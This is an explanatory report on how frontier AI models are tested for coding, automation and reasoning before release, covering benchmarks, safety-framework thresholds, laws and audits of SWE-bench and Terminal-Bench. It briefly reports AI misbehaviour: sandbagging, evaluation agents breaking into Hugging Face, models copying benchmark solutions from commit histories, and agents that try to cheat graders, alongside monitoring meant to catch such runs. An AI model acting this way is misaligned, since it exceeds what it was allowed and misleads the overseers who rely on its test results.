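# Testing frontier AI models for coding, automation and reasoning before release, and how the results shape release decisions

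## What capability tests before a release measure and who uses the results

A capability test measures how well an AI model does a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, preparing a spreadsheet for an investment memo, solving an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, or breaking into a well-defended computer system. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. They use the results to advertise the model and to help judge whether it has become dangerous enough to need special safeguards or a restricted release, or to be withheld.

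### The basic terms

Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. These models can answer a question directly, but many current tests use them as agents, which work through many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser until they finish a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to build a small server program. The agent gets tools and a workspace, and after it writes the code, unit tests (short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should) run against the result.

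In that example, the unit tests are the grader, the part of the test that determines whether the model completed the task. A grader can also be another model or a person, and it can be wrong. Anthropic mentions a run in which the model failed the test as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Agents' Last Exam, for instance, consists of 122 multi-step assignments from professional work. On Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, a single invented citation reduces a submission's score on the main measure to zero, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

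The harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test, and it can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, which puts models from different companies on the same footing, while the other harness let Astra keep it. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

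In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a model, the risks it found and the safeguards it chose. These documents have grown long. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found that the system cards they collected averaged about 30,700 words.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets levels such as High and Critical for each area of risk. Each level is a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The Forum says capability tests serve much the same purpose in all of them, which is to establish whether a model has any of the abilities that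 the developer singled out in advance.

Most of these terms are recent. In 2021, OpenAI researchers published HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises. The model wrote each function from a description, and a program ran unit tests on the answer. SWE-bench followed in 2023 with real bug reports from open-source projects, which require the model to navigate a large existing codebase before changing anything. By 2026, testers were letting models work alone on a computer for much longer. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Safety frameworks also date from 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

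### Two uses of the results for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. The first benchmark on the launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is Agents' Last Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points and cost about a twentieth as much to run. It also beat GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points, for less than a third of the older model's cost. The page then gives results on scientific, legal and office work, many of them with costs. In a September interview, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given the reason, saying that customers want to know the price per task.

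Cost per task is sensible to report because developers pay by the token, a small unit of text, and a model with cheap tokens may use many of them. The saving depends heavily on which tasks the tester picks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of different companies' models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task on its general index and GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). That is a saving of 36%, well below two thirds. Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with a score of 65, compared with Astra's 62.

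On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI compared Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting with Fable 5.2 at its maximum, as IBTimes UK noted. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. These differences don't make OpenAI's claim false, but the claim is about one benchmark under particular conditions, and buyers whose work is different should expect different results.

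OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released the same day, covers the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement (the automation of AI research), along with the safeguards in each area. OpenAI used the test results to judge whether Astra and Sol had reached thresholds defined in the framework, regardless of whether Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2. It concluded that Astra had reached a threshold in all three areas and Sol in two, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

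The same benchmark can be used for both marketing and safety testing. Developers have long advertised their SWE-bench scores, and the Frontier Model Forum also lists SWE-bench among its benchmarks for autonomous capability, since a model that can repair software unaided can probably do other things unaided. Buyers lose money when a score is too high, but safety teams have more to fear from a score that is too low. The model may have been able to do the task but refused, had poor tools, or underperformed on purpose (known as sandbagging). The Forum therefore considers it good practice to check whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability.

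Outsiders use the results too. Campsie and colleagues mention researchers, who need to know whether a reported gain is real, and policymakers, who need to know what evidence of safety exists. Both groups have trouble comparing models from different companies because the companies often choose different tests. Even when companies use the same benchmark, they may run different subsets of it, with different tools and amounts of reasoning effort.

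### The order of events in a release

The steps of a release overlap and vary between companies, but their order is roughly the same. Testing starts with early versions of the model, while the team is still training it. The team can measure perplexity, which is how well the model predicts the next token of a text, on scientific or technical writing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this can give a first indication of ability before ordinary benchmarks are of much use. A benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet gone through fine-tuning, the later training that makes it follow instructions.

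Next, the company's own staff start to use the model. This step is no longer informal for the most capable models. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the stricter rules that followed. Employees could not use GPT-6 Astra until it had passed a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and authority. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Automatic monitors watched every run in which the model had tools, and they could page a human, who could stop the work. OpenAI paused anything that did not comply. For a model of this kind, the company's security staff therefore have a say long before any customer sees the product.

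An assessment team runs the main round of capability tests, and the Forum would keep it separate from the team that built the model for the sake of objectivity. The approach that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model with one that the company has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the team may not need to test biology further. If it scores higher, the team can look for the missing skills that prevent a malicious novice from causing serious harm, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model supplies them. The most resource-intensive approach is to simulate a large part of the threat from start to finish, for example by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure, some with the model's help and some without. Outside bodies may also test the model. For GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's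 AI Security Institute and Apollo Research ran alignment tests, which OpenAI included in the card.

The developer then decides whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. This requires judging what the scores imply about real-world risk, and the Forum asks companies to make clear who is accountable for decisions made on that basis. The company also makes the release decision that follows. Some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, while others require the company to reassess the risk with safeguards in place before it decides. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released, as GPT-6.2 Astra was to paying customers.

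On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring for misaligned behavior to all outside use in which the model has tools. OpenAI says this takes a significant amount of computing power. It also revised the model's system card on three days in the card's first month. Among other changes, it corrected the scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had configured the test wrongly, and it updated some of the alignment tests. Because system cards can change after release, it is worth checking the change log before relying on one.

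### Success on one attempt, on at least one, and on all

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat tasks. Three measures of success are common: the success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and the chance that all of them succeed. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 99.84% (1 − 0.2⁴), and the chance that all four succeed is just under 41% (0.8⁴).

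| Measure | Formula | *p* = 80%, *k* = 4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | *p* | 80% | How often does a single try work? |
| Success on at least one of *k* attempts (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | 99.8% | Can the model do this at all, if it may retry? |
| Success on all *k* attempts (pass^k) | *p*ᵏ | 41% | Can a user count on it every time? |

The gap between the at-least-one rate and the all-attempts rate grows with the number of attempts. In a chart from Anthropic, the first approaches 100% and the second falls to zero by ten attempts. The speed of this change depends on *p*, the chance of success on a single attempt. When *p* is 80%, the model still gets all ten attempts right about 11% of the time.

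The right measure depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can recognize a success. An attacker trying to break into a server can make a hundred attempts and will notice when one works, so a safety team should care whether the model succeeds at least once. A company that wants invoices processed overnight with nobody watching should care whether it succeeds every time. The choice is less obvious for an investment memo, but four drafts of which one is correct are of little use to a reader who would have to check them all to find it.

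The formulas hold for a single task, but published scores are averages over many. A model that always solves half of a benchmark and never solves the other half scores 50% on all three measures. Applied to that average, the formulas would predict 94% for at least one success in four attempts and 6% for four out of four. Real results can show the same effect. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Engadget, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The formula would have predicted 96% within four attempts for the older model. Its failures must have been concentrated in tasks it could rarely solve, where retries hardly help.

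Working backwards from a published figure is just as hard. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures that IBTimes UK reported. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

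## Setting the capability thresholds before testing

Before a developer tests a model, it has to decide which results would worry it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets measurable thresholds for each area of risk, along with a threat model that describes how severe harm could come about. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it also set conditions for tracking a capability. As The Decoder reported, the harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI puts dangers it understands less well into separate research categories.

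Tests of coding, automation and reasoning matter mainly for judging whether a model could automate AI research. A model that writes software, runs experiments and works alone for days could help build its own successors, and AI might then advance faster than people can check new models for dangers.

### The thresholds for AI research

OpenAI applies its High and Critical levels to this area. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and has one for acceleration and one for automation. Amazon has one threshold. Anthropic had two until February 2026, when it replaced them with one that a developer can reach in either of two ways.

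| Developer and edition | Threshold | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it brings a generational improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |
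| Anthropic, March 2025 (replaced) | Lower level (AI R&D-4) | The model can fully automate entry-level AI research work |
| Anthropic, March 2025 (replaced) | Higher level | The model can dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of automation |
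| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Automated AI R&D | The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks |

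These thresholds differ widely. A model that did the work of a good research engineer for every staff member would reach OpenAI's High level but could still fall well short of replacing the staff. In November 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at a threshold for self-improvement, while Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met Anthropic's own threshold. Readers can't tell from these two judgments which model is better at AI research.

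The thresholds also differ in how early they can give a warning. Google DeepMind's acceleration level refers to progress that has already sped up. For earlier notice of any critical level, the company runs early warning tests with an alert threshold, a score indicating that a model might reach the level before the next round of testing. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that expectations matter because, by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research that produced those models is already over.

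Developers revise these documents often, so the date of an edition matters. Anthropic published four revisions of its policy between April and July 2026, which it explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The original 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, and added a threshold for AI research, which it split into two levels in March 2025. The February 2026 rewrite referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant capabilities. It narrowed the definition again in July. By November the company was considering another update, meant to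 preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

None of these four developers makes release depend on a general reasoning score. Anthropic's thresholds concern two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. OpenAI's three areas do not include general reasoning. Google DeepMind has levels for "instrumental reasoning", but they concern a model's ability to evade human control. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not by itself put a model over any of these developers' thresholds.

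Anthropic's doubling condition comes closest to a threshold for reasoning, because it refers to "aggregate capabilities", which a developer would have to estimate from many tests, including tests of reasoning. But the condition depends on how fast capabilities are rising, so no particular level of reasoning would meet it.

### From a harm scenario to a score

To turn a threshold into a test, a developer has to describe a harm, identify the ability it requires, choose an observable proxy for that ability, and decide which score would rule the ability out. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a good example because the company has published several versions of it and some of the difficulties it had with them.

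When Anthropic added the threshold in 2024, it feared that models would advance AI so quickly and unpredictably that nobody could evaluate the new risks in time. The current edition adds that automated AI research could make all the other dangers Anthropic tracks, including weapons, develop very fast. A harm scenario like this is a judgment about which futures are worth preparing for, and it has to be written down before a test can be based on it.

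In March 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold was the full automation of entry-level AI research work. This is a reasonable threshold, but not the only one. A model that does half of every researcher's job might speed up a company's progress a lot, while one that replaces beginners might add very little if progress is limited by experienced people's ideas or the supply of computing power. The threshold in the current policy is the ability to replace the entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, which is much further away.

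Companies have to use shorter tasks as a proxy for a junior researcher's work, because they can't try a new model in the job for a year before deciding whether to release it. Anthropic's first policy specified tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but the company had replaced them with other tasks by the time of its 2024 review. Any such set leaves out part of the job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and largely miss how researchers come up with ideas and choose among them. It is also unclear how much more productive a higher score makes a real research team, since the model has to fit into the way the team works.

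Testers can set a threshold score below which a model is judged to lack an ability. Suppose any system able to do a junior researcher's job would score at least 60% on a set of programming tasks. A model that scores 30% then can't do the job. This inference holds only if the job really requires those tasks and the testers got the model's best performance. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers, but it thought the resulting risk of underestimating the model was low.

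A high score doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold. A model that gets 90% on the same tasks may still be unable to choose a research question or notice that an experiment has gone wrong. The developer has only lost its evidence that the model is safe on this point. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in an unreleased model.

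The ruling-out score also needs a safety margin, since a developer doesn't test a model every day while training it. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The tests were supposed to show that a model could be scaled up by this much without reaching the threshold. A year later Anthropic said its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer, and that in one domain it had relied on past observations and rough predictions instead. It then dropped the number from the policy.

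### The doubling condition

The current policy keeps these steps but, for the doubling condition, the proxy is a trend across models and no longer a set of tasks. Let *r* be the present pace of progress, *b* the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and *f* the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. The condition is then

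*r* ≥ 2 × max(*b*, *f*)

It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than adding staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress is a stricter requirement than it sounds because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9²), so a year of doubled progress must bring the same. An 18-fold gain in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

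The July 2026 revision specified how the threshold applies when AI help only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a capability index has never risen faster than 12 points a year without AI help, and would now rise by only 5 because computing power is scarce. If AI tools keep it rising by 12, they have more than doubled the pace expected without them, but the threshold is still 24, twice the larger of the two baselines (12 and 5). Anthropic reasoned that progress might continue at a constant rate in this case, whereas it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.

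Every term requires judgment. Nobody can observe *b*, the pace there would have been without AI help. The value of *f* depends on when that help became significant. If the developer sets this date too late, the baseline includes some progress that AI had already accelerated, and the threshold becomes harder to reach. The choice of models also affects the estimated acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's unreleased models to the trend raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

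Small differences like these can determine whether a company close to a threshold is judged to have crossed it. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the factor below two, but in November it determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

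### Whether a developer could fail its own thresholds

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether frameworks that leave this much room for judgment commit companies to anything. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes its decisions.

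Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

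Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, where even the best practice scored only 39%. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state how likely and how severe a harm they would accept, tie measurable signs of risk to that limit, and name the safeguards they would apply when each sign appeared. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could check. Most also reserved the right to decide on major steps later, writing, for example, that they "may consider" a pause in development. The researchers concluded that such commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to check afterward whether it kept its word.

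There are reasons to be cautious about the percentages. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, which had graded frameworks before, and their criteria came from a paper led by one of them. They scored whether a commitment was present on paper, which may differ from what a company does. They acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment and that low scores may be natural in a young field. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since rewritten. The evidence on wording is more reliable than the ranking because anyone can look up the quoted phrases.

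The same problem soon arose in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The same article included the view that a model might have to exploit a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Both readings were possible after the incident, which suggests a weakness in a threshold meant to settle such questions beforehand.

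Anthropic has argued that more precision would not have helped much. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if it was far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place, so it needed a yes-or-no result. But in its experience, tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or raise an alarm well before there was real danger, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also came to see fixed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid.

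Since February 2026, Anthropic has therefore published risk reports every three to six months. In them it still uses the thresholds as reference points, estimates the risk remaining after safeguards for each threat and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. In rewriting the policy, Anthropic also dropped its earlier pledge to pause. It gave competition as another reason for the rewrite, arguing that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

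Tests become outdated, which is a good reason not to fix a score years ahead but a much weaker reason not to fix one for the next model. A team that knows which tests it will run next month can write down which results would change its mind, and an outsider could then check whether they did. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

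The critics' remedy also has limits. "Entry-level AI research work" is fairly concrete, but Anthropic still relied on subjective assessments because it had no test that could settle the question, and better wording would not have supplied one.

### What the law requires

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but legislators have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

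In the European Union, the duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the AI Act's code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The code also expects independent outside evaluators to test these models, with some exceptions. Publishing the framework matters less here because its main reader is the regulator.

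California relies more on publication. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. It does not require them to have the framework audited. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state.

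These laws let developers choose their own thresholds for AI research. Under SB 53, a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to word their commitments loosely, because a promise to withhold any model scoring above a stated level is easier to enforce than a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

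## Testing software engineering

Coding tests provide evidence about whether a model has reached the thresholds for AI research. They are also easier to grade than tests of most other work, because a program can run the finished code and check what it does. In the best-known benchmarks, a model has to make changes that people have already made to real software projects.

### How a SWE-bench task works

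SWE-bench draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. Users report a problem with a project by opening an issue. A developer with a solution submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version of the code. Each task pairs a resolved issue with the pull request that resolved it.

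The model gets the text of the issue and a snapshot of the code from before the fix. It returns a patch, a set of changes to the files. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the problem. The second set consists of regression tests, which passed on the old code and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. If any test in either set fails, the model fails the task.

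One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its `authenticate` function checks a visitor's username and password, and according to the issue, it shouldn't query the database when there is no username. The model has to find this function among Django's many files, identify that it looks up the username without checking that there is one, and change it. Django's developers fixed it by adding two lines that end the function immediately if the username or password is missing.

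The model doesn't have to write the same two lines, since any patch that passes the tests counts. A patch that made the function always return immediately would also prevent the needless query, but nobody could log in. The regression tests are meant to catch that kind of mistake.

Building a benchmark this way takes little work, because the issues, fixes and tests already exist. But developers wrote the tests to check one particular solution, and the benchmark uses them to judge every other solution.

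### Faulty tests and remembered answers

When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. The score was low partly because some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected correct fixes or failed because of the machine's Python version. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three independently reviewing each one, and kept 500. These make up SWE-bench Verified, whose scores soon became standard in announcements of new models.

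By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

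The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover more than the task description does. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with the same function. The task describes one of them, but the tests check all three, and OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but still failed the task. Another 5.1% had other faults.

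These shares amount to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently are less likely to have tests that reject correct work, but nobody in this audit checked whether those tests also accept incorrect work. If the 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The ceiling may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI describes the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" and a model might guess a function's name. Still, the best models already scored so close to 84% that a difference of a few points between them meant little.

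Some models did know details that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly call for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

To test whether other companies' models had also been trained on the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. For the `authenticate` task, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines added by the fix from a short hint. GPT-5 was given the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many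 tasks were affected, so the effect on any model's score is unknown.

Faulty tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

Scale AI, a data company, had designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment on each. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).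 Five engineers separately reviewed every suspicious task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The faults include the two from the earlier audit, along with descriptions that mislead the model and tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. The top score, 80.3%, means 587 solved tasks. If the engineers were right about the 249 tasks they faulted, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the successes were on broken tasks. Lax tests help explain these successes, but they were the fault the engineers named most often in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 successes remain to be explained. Either the model guessed or knew an unstated requirement, or the engineers judged some tasks too harshly.

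There is evidence for the first explanation. Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Estimates of how many tasks are broken vary, however. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, partly because a task with lax tests is broken but can still be solved.

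### Longer jobs at a terminal

Terminal-Bench tests agents on some of the many technical jobs that developers do besides fixing reported bugs. The agents work by typing commands into a computer's text interface, and they can produce database snapshots, chip designs, mathematical proofs that a computer can check, or music scores. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, each with its own computing environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests, according to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced it.

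More than 100 people contributed to Terminal-Bench 3.0 as authors or reviewers. Before the team accepts a task, it runs the reference solution, an ordinary frontier agent and an agent that tries to cheat. Experts in the field also check that the instructions and the tests match. During a run, the agent works in one container (an isolated software environment), and the finished files then go to a second container for grading. This separation prevents many ways of tampering with the grader and lets the team regrade old files if it later corrects a test.

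The team gives agents full internet access because it thinks they show their abilities best with all their tools. It instructs them not to look for solutions to the specific task, and found this "surprisingly effective". This is still weaker protection than keeping the answers private.

The first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed about 34% of its attempts. In version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave agents eight hours for every task, so frontier models now rarely run out of time. The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two had solutions on the internet, two led models to refuse, and two had quality or compatibility problems that the team couldn't resolve.

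In September 2026, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* reported Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.6% for Claude Opus 5. The same table gives 44.5% for Claude Fable 5, which had scored 33.8% when the Terminal-Bench team ran it on version 3.0. The tasks and the time limit had changed between versions, and the two runs may also have differed in other ways, so the difference of almost 11 points doesn't show that the model improved.

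The team now numbers its versions so that users can see which results remain comparable. If the first number changes, testers have to run the models again. If the second changes, they only have to regrade the old files, and if only the third changes, the old results still count. This is a sensible response to the trouble with SWE-bench, since any large benchmark will contain mistakes. In May 2026, for example, Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 tasks. In one, the instructions called for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but the tests were written for the SQL dialect of a different system, Spark. After the corrections, every task had been solved at least once.

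Most remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals and answers that exceed the output length limit. A buyer may reasonably count these as failures, but a safety team should treat them as missing data.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a sound test checks only what the code does. A project's maintainers also care whether they can read and change the code later, and they may notice errors that the tests missed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much difference the maintainers' review makes. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged.

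The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. Some rejections were a matter of taste, and others may reflect standards that have changed since the original merge. A raw acceptance rate therefore makes the models look worse than they are, so METR divided each rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They often objected to code quality, for example when a patch didn't follow the project's conventions. But they also found patches that broke other code or didn't solve the issue, even though they passed every test.

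METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. It showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found many tests that reject correct solutions, but the two samples are very different. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR used a small set from three projects, which did not include pylint or SymPy.

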